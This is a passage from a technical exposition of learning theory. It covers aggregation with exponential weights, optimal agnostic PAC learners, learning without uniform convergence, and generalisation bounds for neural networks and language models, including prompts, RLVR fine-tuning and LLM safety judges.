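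The learner can compute this from the data. With k = 0 it is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. If the eigenvalues halve at each step, starting from 1/2, the best choice is k = 10, which gives about 0.0013. The theorem behind this bound requires a loss that satisfies the variance condition. The squared error does so when the functions are bounded and form a convex class, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members.

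### Averaging instead of selecting

A finite set of functions is not convex, and with the squared error this can mean that selecting one of them requires many examples. Suppose the class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.505. The prediction 1 has the lower risk, by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, ERM picks 0 about 16% of the time, and any rule that must choose one of the two has the same difficulty, because it has to detect which way a slightly biased coin leans. The average of the two functions, the constant 1/2, has a risk about 0.25 lower than either.

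Rigollet and Tsybakov (2012), in *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting*, consider N given functions, fixed inputs and outcomes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. They prove that for some sets of functions, every rule that selects one of them has a worst-case average excess risk of at least a constant times σ√(ln N/n). Adding a penalty to the training error does not help. The remedy is to give each function fⱼ a weight proportional to

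exp( −n L̂(fⱼ)/T )

and predict with the weighted average. The parameter T is the temperature. For T ≥ 4σ², the average excess risk over the best single function is at most T ln N/n.

When the inputs are random, as in the rest of the theory, exponential weights alone achieve this order without extra assumptions. This was an open question until July 2026, when Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel proved it in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*. For squared error with predictions and outcomes in [0,1], T = 4 gives an average excess risk of at most 4 ln N/(n+1). The table compares this bound with the earlier ERM bound, √(ln N/(2n)), for a million functions.

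| Average excess risk at most | ERM | Exponential weights, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,760 | 1,100 |
| 0.005 | 276,000 | 11,100 |

The proof is short. Take n + 1 examples and predict each one from the other n. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that the loss of the weighted average on the left-out example is at most the average of the individual losses, weighted as if that example had been included. Let Sⱼ be the total loss of fⱼ on all n + 1 examples and pⱼ its weight when computed from all of them. Summing over the examples bounds the total loss by Σ pⱼSⱼ, and

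Σ pⱼSⱼ = −T ln Σ exp(−Sⱼ/T) + T Σ pⱼ ln(1/pⱼ) ≤ min Sⱼ + T ln N.

The inequality holds because the sum of exponentials is at least its largest term and the entropy Σ pⱼ ln(1/pⱼ) is at most ln N. Dividing by n + 1 and averaging over samples gives the bound.

If the temperature T is too small, nearly all the weight goes to the function with the lowest training error, and the method behaves like ERM. If T grows with n, the weights become too uniform. The guarantee covers only the excess risk averaged over samples. At every temperature there are problems where, with at least a constant probability, the excess risk is of larger order than ln N/n. The average excess risk can still be small because a weighted average of functions may have a lower risk than all of them, which makes the excess risk negative on other samples.

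Averaging does not help with every loss. The hinge loss is linear for predictions between −1 and 1, so averaging functions with values in that range only averages their losses. Lecué shows that √(ln N/n) is the best order for the hinge loss too, and that ln N/n is possible for losses with more curvature. He remarks that ERM is thus theoretically optimal mainly for non-convex losses, where it is hard to compute.

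### Leaving the class in binary classification

With the 0–1 loss, a learner can still gain by returning a rule outside the class. For example, the class of 20 rules on 20 points, each labelling exactly one point 1 and all others 0, has VC dimension 1. If the examples are spread evenly over 19 of the points and always have label 0, the only rule in the class with no errors is the one that labels the missing point 1. Every other rule in the class errs on 1/19 of the examples, or 5.3%.

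ERM has to guess which unseen point to mark, so it needs to see nearly all 19 points, which takes about 97 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a label 1, and then marks that point, needs only 59 examples for any distribution on which some rule in the class never errs. With 2,000 points and ε = 0.0005, ERM needs about 19,700 examples and the other learner about 6,000. The ratio of ERM's sample requirement to the other learner's grows like ln(1/ε).

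Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, credit Hanneke with the first learner that removes this logarithm in the zero-error case. A majority vote of three rules without training errors also does so. For noisy labels, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi had established a lower bound of order

√( L(h\*)(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n

on the excess risk, but nobody knew whether any learner attained it at every noise level. The known bounds for ERM contain an extra factor √ln(1/L(h\*)) in the part of the square root that depends on d, and an extra ln(n/d) in the term d/n.

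In August 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues constructed a learner that attains the bound for every value of L(h\*) without knowing that value. The 2^(n+1) ways to label the n labelled emails and one new email can be pictured as the corners of an (n+1)-dimensional cube, with an edge between two labellings that differ on a single email. The known labels leave two candidate corners, joined by an edge. The learner puts an arrow on every edge without looking at the labels, then predicts the new email's label from the candidate corner that the arrow points to.

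If each email takes a turn as the new one, the number of wrong predictions equals the number of arrows that leave the true corner. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that some arrangement of the arrows keeps this number, at every corner, to at most

k + 120√(dk) + 7202d,

where k is the fewest errors that any rule in the class makes on that labelling. Rademacher complexity supplies the extra terms. The proof hides a random half of the emails, fits the best rule in the class to the rest and bounds its surplus errors on the hidden half by the complexity of the class. The coefficient of k is exactly 1, whereas an earlier construction by Long had 15, which would have allowed the learner many times the error of the best rule. Averaging such predictors over successively longer parts of the sample turns this into a guarantee that holds with high probability.

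The result establishes the sample requirement up to a constant factor, but the constant in its bound, 2 × 10⁸, is too large for direct practical use. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 67 billion examples even if the best rule makes no errors.

### Learning without uniform convergence

For some problems, uniform convergence needs far more examples than learning does. One example is a loss that includes a random fee unrelated to the learner's choice. The fee adds the same amount to the empirical risk of every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect which one ERM picks. But if the fee can be arbitrarily large, no sample size brings the empirical risks close to the true ones. Cheng and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the loss of a fixed reference choice before comparing the methods.

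A gap remains after this correction in stochastic convex optimisation. The learner chooses a vector w with p coordinates and length at most R. Each example defines a convex loss that changes by at most t when w moves a distance t. Cheng and colleagues collect the orders of the sample requirement. The last column evaluates these orders at R = 1, p = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, without constants.

| Method | Order of the sample requirement | Value |
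|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | (R²/ε²)(p + ln(1/δ)) | 4 million |
| ERM | Rp/ε + (R²/ε²) ln(1/δ) | 201,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | (R²/ε²) ln(1/δ) | 1,200 |

ERM needs accurate empirical risks only near the minimum, so it can succeed before uniform convergence holds. Stochastic gradient descent moves w a small step for each example. If it uses every example only once, each one is independent of the current w, so the selection bias that uniform convergence controls does not build up. For linear scores, the norm-based bound BR/√n already gave a uniform convergence guarantee that does not depend on p, but this does not hold for convex losses in general.

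The gap depends on the losses being convex. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the losses need not be convex, all three requirements have the order (R²/ε²)(p + ln(1/δ)) when the best possible algorithm replaces gradient descent.

For non-convex losses, requiring the coordinates of w to be whole numbers can reduce the number of examples needed. A whole-number vector of length at most 3 has at most nine nonzero coordinates, so for p = 10,000 the logarithm of the number of such vectors is about 76. A quantity of about 72 replaces p in the sample requirement. Uniform convergence, ERM and the best algorithm all need a number of examples of this order, so in this case the log-cardinality term measures the difficulty correctly.

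For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least at some minimum rate in every direction, restricting the learner to whole numbers increases the number of examples needed. Let the loss be (w − z)², where z is 1 with a probability near 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A learner who may choose any real w takes the sample mean and has an average excess risk of about 1/(4n), which is 0.005 at 50 examples. A learner restricted to 0 and 1 has to guess which value of z is more likely, and needs about 1,160 examples in the worst case to reach the same average excess risk. In general, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of ε grows from order 1/ε to order 1/ε².

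ERM also needs fewer examples than uniform convergence here. Strong convexity keeps ERM near the optimum, so vectors far from it don't matter. If the coordinates range from −100 to 100 and the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, uniform convergence needs about 1,000 times as many examples as ERM. If they range over all whole numbers, uniform convergence never holds, but ERM still succeeds with a finite sample.

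### One distribution at a time

In the worst-case bounds, the hardest distribution can change with n, as in the coin argument, where the bias is of order √(d/n). If the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows, the bias stays fixed too, and the learner eventually detects it. Hanneke and Moran (2026) show in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that, for a fixed distribution, ERM on any finite class learns at an exponential rate.

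Let g be the gap in true risk between the best rule and the next best, with ties for best counted as one. The two-sided union bound with margin g/2 then limits the average excess risk of ERM to

2N exp(−g²n/2).

For a million rules and a gap g of 0.05, the exponential bound is about 0.00003 at 20,000 examples and 10⁻¹⁰ at 30,000, while the worst-case bound √(ln N/(2n)) is still 0.019 and 0.015. But if the gap is 0.001, the exponential bound stays above 1 until the sample reaches 29 million examples. The learner does not know g, so it cannot use this guarantee to decide when to stop collecting data.

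Learning is slower for infinite classes. Hanneke and Moran prove that the best rate for a fixed distribution is either nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. Every infinite class with a finite VC dimension has one of the first two rates. Thresholds on the whole numbers have the nearly exponential rate and thresholds on the real line have the second, because a binary search for the threshold can go on forever on the real line but not on the whole numbers. On the whole numbers, the first answer that places the threshold below some point leaves only finitely many possibilities.

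The exponential rate does not carry over to a growing class, because the gap can shrink as rules are added. In the example with n/10 cells and labels that are 1 with probability 0.6, the best and second-best rules differ in a single cell, so the gap is 2/n. The exponent g²n/2 is also 2/n, which tends to zero. Each fixed class in this sequence is learnable at an exponential rate, but the excess risk of ERM does not shrink as n and the class grow together.

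## Do these bounds say anything about large neural networks?

A language model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(1.12 × 10¹¹) different settings, so ln N is about 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With 10¹² independent examples, the bound √(ln N/(2n)) on the average generalisation gap is about 0.2. With 10⁹ examples it is about 6, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1 because the gap cannot exceed 1. The same training data can give either result, depending on whether tokens (words or pieces of words) or documents count as examples, since 10¹² tokens may make up 10⁹ documents of 1,000 tokens each.

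### Tokens and documents

Hoeffding's inequality needs independent losses, but the losses on tokens from one document are dependent, because the tokens share a subject, an author and a language, and each token depends on the ones before it. A model that handles legal prose badly will do badly on most of a contract, so the contract's 1,000 losses carry much less information than 1,000 independent ones. If all tokens in a document had the same loss, 10¹² tokens from 10⁹ documents would carry exactly as much information as 10⁹ examples. Documents are closer to independent, but there are too few of them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

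A different argument makes it possible to count tokens as samples. Given the tokens before it, each token has an expected loss, and the difference between its actual loss and this expectation has mean zero. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality used the same property, so the exponential-moment argument still works even though the tokens are dependent. Lotfi and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2024, and Finzi and colleagues build on it.

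The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only the expected loss on the next token in contexts that the training data contain. If a training document begins "The defendant", the guarantee takes into account the other words that could have come next, but it does not cover documents with openings that do not appear in the training data. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that a model that predicts well in the training contexts will also do well on whole new documents, but they leave this as an open question.

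Even if each token counts as an example, the bound need not shrink as models grow. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical rule for dividing a computing budget between parameters and data, the recommended ratio is about one parameter for every 20 tokens at any budget. The log-cardinality term is then a fixed multiple of n, as in the earlier schedule N_n = 2^(cn). With 16-bit parameters, the bound stays at 0.53 as the model and its training set grow together.

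### Networks that fit random labels

Counting settings already gave useless bounds for much smaller networks, and an experiment showed that Rademacher complexity does no better. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. With the correct labels, one network with about 1.65 million parameters made no training errors and classified 86% to 89% of new images correctly, depending on the regularisation. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same network again. It still made no training errors, but it classified only about 10% of new images correctly, which is the rate expected from guessing.

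Because the network can fit any labels, the empirical Rademacher complexity of its losses takes its largest possible value, 1/2, and the bound on the gap is at least 1. Bounding the gap by counting 32-bit parameters instead gives about 19. The paper also proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n points with d coordinates, which is about 103,000 weights for 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each.

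The bounds hold in both runs. But both use the same network and images, so any measure of the whole class has the same value in each. Such a measure therefore cannot account for why the gap between training and test error is 11 to 14 percentage points with correct labels and about 90 with random ones.

One response is to measure the complexity of a smaller class, as norm-based bounds and local Rademacher complexity do. Training on natural images may reach only a small set of networks, over which uniform convergence holds.

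### Uniform convergence over the networks that training finds

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that even this can fail. They set aside atypical samples, keep only the classifiers that training produces on the typical ones, and find the largest discrepancy between true and empirical risk among those classifiers. No bound based on two-sided uniform convergence can be smaller than this discrepancy, under any assumptions about the algorithm.

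Their main example is a linear classifier, described here with round numbers. There are 1,000 training examples, each with a label of +1 or −1. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.0112 times the label, and a million coordinates of Gaussian noise, which together form a vector of length about 1. Training multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results to get the weight vector. The classifier predicts the sign of the inner product of the weights and the input.

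Multiplying each prediction score by the correct label makes a positive result mean a right answer. On a fresh example, the signal contributes 1,000 × 0.0112² = 0.125 and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 0.032, so the classifier errs about once in 25,000 examples. On a training example, the score is about 1.125, because the weights include that example's own noise, which adds another 1.

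If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels, the new sample is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. Each example's own noise now subtracts 1 from its score instead of adding 1, which leaves a score of about −0.875. The classifier is therefore wrong on all 1,000 reversed examples, although its true risk is almost 0. This makes the largest discrepancy close to 1, so a bound based on it is useless for classifiers that are nearly always right.

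Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, both in 1,000 dimensions. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new points were distributed like a fresh sample, but the network misclassified nearly all of them even though its test error was small.

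The first of several replies is that the classifier looks worse than it is on the reversed sample, which does no harm to a bound on L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ). This one-sided gap is small for the classifiers that training finds, but only because their true risks are small, which is what the bound was supposed to prove. A learner who defines the class by something measurable, such as the length of the weight vector, has to include other classifiers. Reversing the sign of the signal weight gives a vector of the same length that still classifies every training example correctly, with a score of about 0.875, but misclassifies nearly every fresh one.

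Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, studied a linear regression problem with many uninformative features. They narrowed the class to predictors of bounded norm that fit the training data perfectly. Uniform convergence over this class was enough to prove that the error of its minimum-norm predictor approaches the best possible error. Two-sided uniform convergence over all predictors of bounded norm was not enough to prove this.

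Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed analysing a simpler substitute for the trained predictor. In the linear example, we can get this substitute by deleting the million noise weights. It uses only the signal and never errs, and uniform convergence easily gives a bound for such a simple class. The trained classifier disagrees with the substitute on only one in 25,000 fresh examples, so the trained classifier's true risk is at most 1/25,000.

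### Paying for the description of one model

Code-length bounds also replace the trained network with a simpler one. The complexity term in the Occam bound derived earlier counts only the bits that describe the chosen rule, regardless of how many other rules the architecture could produce. The learner can therefore train a large network, compress it, and apply the bound to the compressed version.

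In the random-label experiment, the network reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes. Nearly every such labelling takes about 166,000 bits to describe, because there are 10^50,000 possible labellings. The margin in the Occam bound is then 1.07, which makes the bound useless, as it has to be for a network that only guesses on new images. A network trained on correct labels can be far more compressible. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters, which limits its error to at most 16.6% with at least 95% confidence.

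The compression is necessary because the trained classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's example cannot have a short description. If it did, a two-sided Occam bound would rule out its failure on the reversed sample. For most samples, describing the classifier takes at least 2,880 bits, and at that length the bound is 1. After we delete the noise weights, one bit is enough to record the sign of the signal weight.

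If documents are the examples, 10⁹ of them and a margin of 0.05 allow a language model about 7 million bits, or 0.9 megabytes. The seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, about 15,500 times as much. Finzi and colleagues describe earlier document-level bounds that needed more than hundredfold compression, which they say "cripples model performance". Two ways to avoid such compression are to count tokens instead of documents and to describe only a small change to an existing model.

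### Bounds for whole language models

Finzi and colleagues measure sample size in tokens. The loss they bound is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token, measured in nats. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share of the uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary, which keeps every probability above a known minimum.

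Let C be the length of the description in nats per training token. With b bits per parameter, C is b ln 2 times the number of parameters per token, plus a negligible term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the compressed and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original by at most

C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + (quantisation gap),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the parameters. Earlier work had √C in the first term. The improvement to C comes from an inequality that uses the observed variation of the loss, much as Bernstein's inequality improved on Hoeffding's.

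They illustrate the sizes with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter.

| Part of the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Description length, C ln V | 1.2 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Variation of the loss, Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Rounding the parameters | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss in such a model is about 2 nats, so the bound on the expected loss is about 3.8. Uniform guessing among all tokens gives a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to guessing among about 45. The bound guarantees that the model has learned a great deal about text, but it still allows an expected loss far above the measured training loss.

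To test the theory, Finzi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. They rounded the parameters to four bits and set δ = 0.01. Rounding broke the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, so they left it out of the comparison. Among the other models, the bound improved with size because the loss varied less and the rounding did less damage. But at four bits per parameter, the bound's two largest terms add up to about 2 nats at every size, since the number of parameters per token stays fixed.

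The bound shrinks with scale only if the description grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues estimate the description's length in another way. In their setup, a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender transmits the training text token by token, encoding each token with the current model, and both then train on that token. The length of the full message is the sum of the losses during training, and at the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the length of the text encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model.

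For the Pythia models, this estimate grows roughly like the square root of the number of parameters. It is larger than the four-bit count at the sizes Finzi and colleagues tested, but they project that it falls below that count at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The gap would then tend to zero even as the models keep growing in proportion to the data. This argument is not a proof, because the subtracted term is an estimate and not a strict lower bound. It also assumes the shape of the loss curve, and Finzi and colleagues say that it does not explain why the model contains so little information.

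### Bounds for small changes to a fixed model

A learner who adapts an existing model needs to describe only the change. The billions of parameters in the base model add nothing to the description length, because the decoder already has them. The guarantee requires that the base model not depend on the sample, so it fails if the base model was trained on the examples used to compute the bound. Such overlap is hard to rule out for public benchmarks and models trained on web text.

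#### A prompt

The smallest change to a trained model is a new instruction. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that makes the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech in online comments. They used the 0–1 loss, and the theory assumes an independent sample. Prompts are encoded with a language model, which describes a text of probability P in about log₂(1/P) bits, so natural wording has a short description. After a sentence that introduces the task, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits.

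With 160 examples, the bound on this prompt's error is 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its measured test error is 11.2%. The Occam bound gives about 38% from the same training error, description length and sample size. Both bounds are better than the 50% error of random guessing, but not by much. A longer prompt, which the search had optimised for accuracy alone, had a description length of about 120 bits and a bound above 100%. Its test error was slightly higher, at 14.1%, but the two prompts' confidence intervals overlap.

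#### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that got correct answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model on new problems from the training distribution.

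Such a model samples its answers, so its loss on a given prompt can vary. Zhu and colleagues move the randomness out of the model by adding an independent random number from a suitable distribution to the score of every possible token, then choosing the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the union bound applies as before.

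They first train a "teacher" with a standard fine-tuning method and then train a much more restricted "student" to imitate it. The student changes the base model through 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound does not depend on how the learner found the student, so the teacher's complexity does not affect it. The table shows the margin between measured and guaranteed accuracy, calculated from the paper's formula at 95% confidence.

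| Task | Training prompts | Description of the change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The student's guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, so training taught the student something that holds beyond the training problems. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the teacher has no useful bound.

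The theory assumes that prompts are independent, but those in the last row may not be, because the 2.5 million database queries refer to only 16,583 databases. If the databases were the independent draws, as documents were for language models, the margin would exceed 40 points.

#### Judges of other models' outputs

Companies increasingly use language models to judge whether the outputs of other models are safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) adapts five such judges to four labelled datasets of prompts paired with responses. It bounds their 0–1 loss and their Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The bounds hold only if the examples are drawn independently and the model that writes the responses, its instructions and the distribution of prompts stay the same once the judge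 is in use.

Their most compact method learns as few as one number per layer and stores these numbers with a shared scale. For a judge with 32 layers and two bits per number, the description is 80 bits long. The standard method, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to the network's weights and needs between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The table gives the range of the bounds over the five judges for the 0–1 loss at 95% confidence. The bound for LoRA is 100% for every judge.

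| Data set | Examples | Bound, compact method | Test error, compact method | Test error, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On the largest data set, the bound is within two percentage points of the measured error for every judge. For the Brier loss on BeaverTails, the bounds range from 0.129 to 0.160 and the measured values from 0.122 to 0.147. But the judges with good guarantees have higher error than those without, often nearly twice as high on the smallest data sets.

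A held-out set would often give a better guarantee. Suppose a learner trains with LoRA on 592 of the Egida examples and tests on the other 200. If the measured error stayed near 10%, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the true error to about 19%, roughly half the compact method's bound. Lamb and colleagues prefer code-length bounds partly because labelled safety data are scarce, and partly because a held-out score doesn't show which properties of a model make it generalise. They find that description length predicts the tightness of the bound better than base model size does.

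### What do the bounds explain?

Wilson concludes from results like these that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. In this view, Rademacher complexity and VC dimension are the wrong tools because they penalise a class for what it could fit, whereas code-length bounds penalise only what the learner chose. The closely related PAC-Bayes bounds do the same by comparing a learned distribution over hypotheses with one fixed in advance. Both kinds of bound have existed for decades and hold for classes of any size.

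Wilson supports this with simple models that behave like neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with its higher-order coefficients penalised more heavily than its lower-order ones, can fit pure noise exactly, but if the data lie near a straight line it produces something close to one. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, can also fit CIFAR-10 perfectly when some of the labels are wrong, and still predict reasonably well on new images. Like large networks, these models combine a flexible class with a preference for its simple members.

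This account doesn't explain where the preference comes from in neural networks. Wilson describes evidence that larger networks end up more compressible after training than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question. The training algorithm may not be the main cause. Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until a network fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

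Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, object that a bound on overfitting is only half of an explanation. Their example is an unknown function f whose inputs and outputs are integers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. A learner has observed that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, but f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the observations just as well and sends 0 to 9 instead of 0.

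The first rule belongs to the class of all linear rules a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of all rules x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so every bound based on ln N is the same for both. If the true function is f(x) = x, the best rule in the second class is right on at most 3 of the 19 inputs, because a cubic equation modulo 19 has at most three solutions. The learner who uses the second class will have a small generalisation gap but an error rate of at least 84%.

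The theory controls the estimation error and leaves the approximation error to the learner's judgement. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience alone cannot justify this judgement, because however many complete functions a learner has seen, the number of ways to continue the sequence is the same for every possible next function. Choosing a code instead of a class still requires judgement. A code that gives short descriptions to the right rules leads to good guarantees, but any rule can have a short description in some code.

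Ebtekar and colleagues ask why a new problem should have any hypothesis with a short description and a low training error. Wilson's bounds hold without an answer, because the learner computes them after training. If the trained hypothesis has a low training error and a short description in a code fixed beforehand, the guarantee applies whatever the reason. The two positions conflict only if explaining generalisation has to include predicting in advance that such a hypothesis will exist.

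Their own answer starts from a mixture of predictors, in which predictor i has weight w_i and the weights add up to at most one. The mixture gives any sequence of data at least w_i times the probability that predictor i gives it, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most ln(1/w_i). This holds with no assumption about the data's distribution. Solomonoff induction, proposed in 1964, applies this to all computer programs and gives shorter programs larger weights.

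The result still depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the programs use all the information the learner already has, including existing software and data. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. The method's predictions may still be inaccurate, but no realistic alternative would be much more accurate. No computer can carry out the method exactly.

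It is uncertain whether real networks resemble this ideal, and Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that an unusually large share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to compute one of these simpler functions. Nobody has shown that the same holds for short programs in general, or that practical training methods also favour simpler functions.
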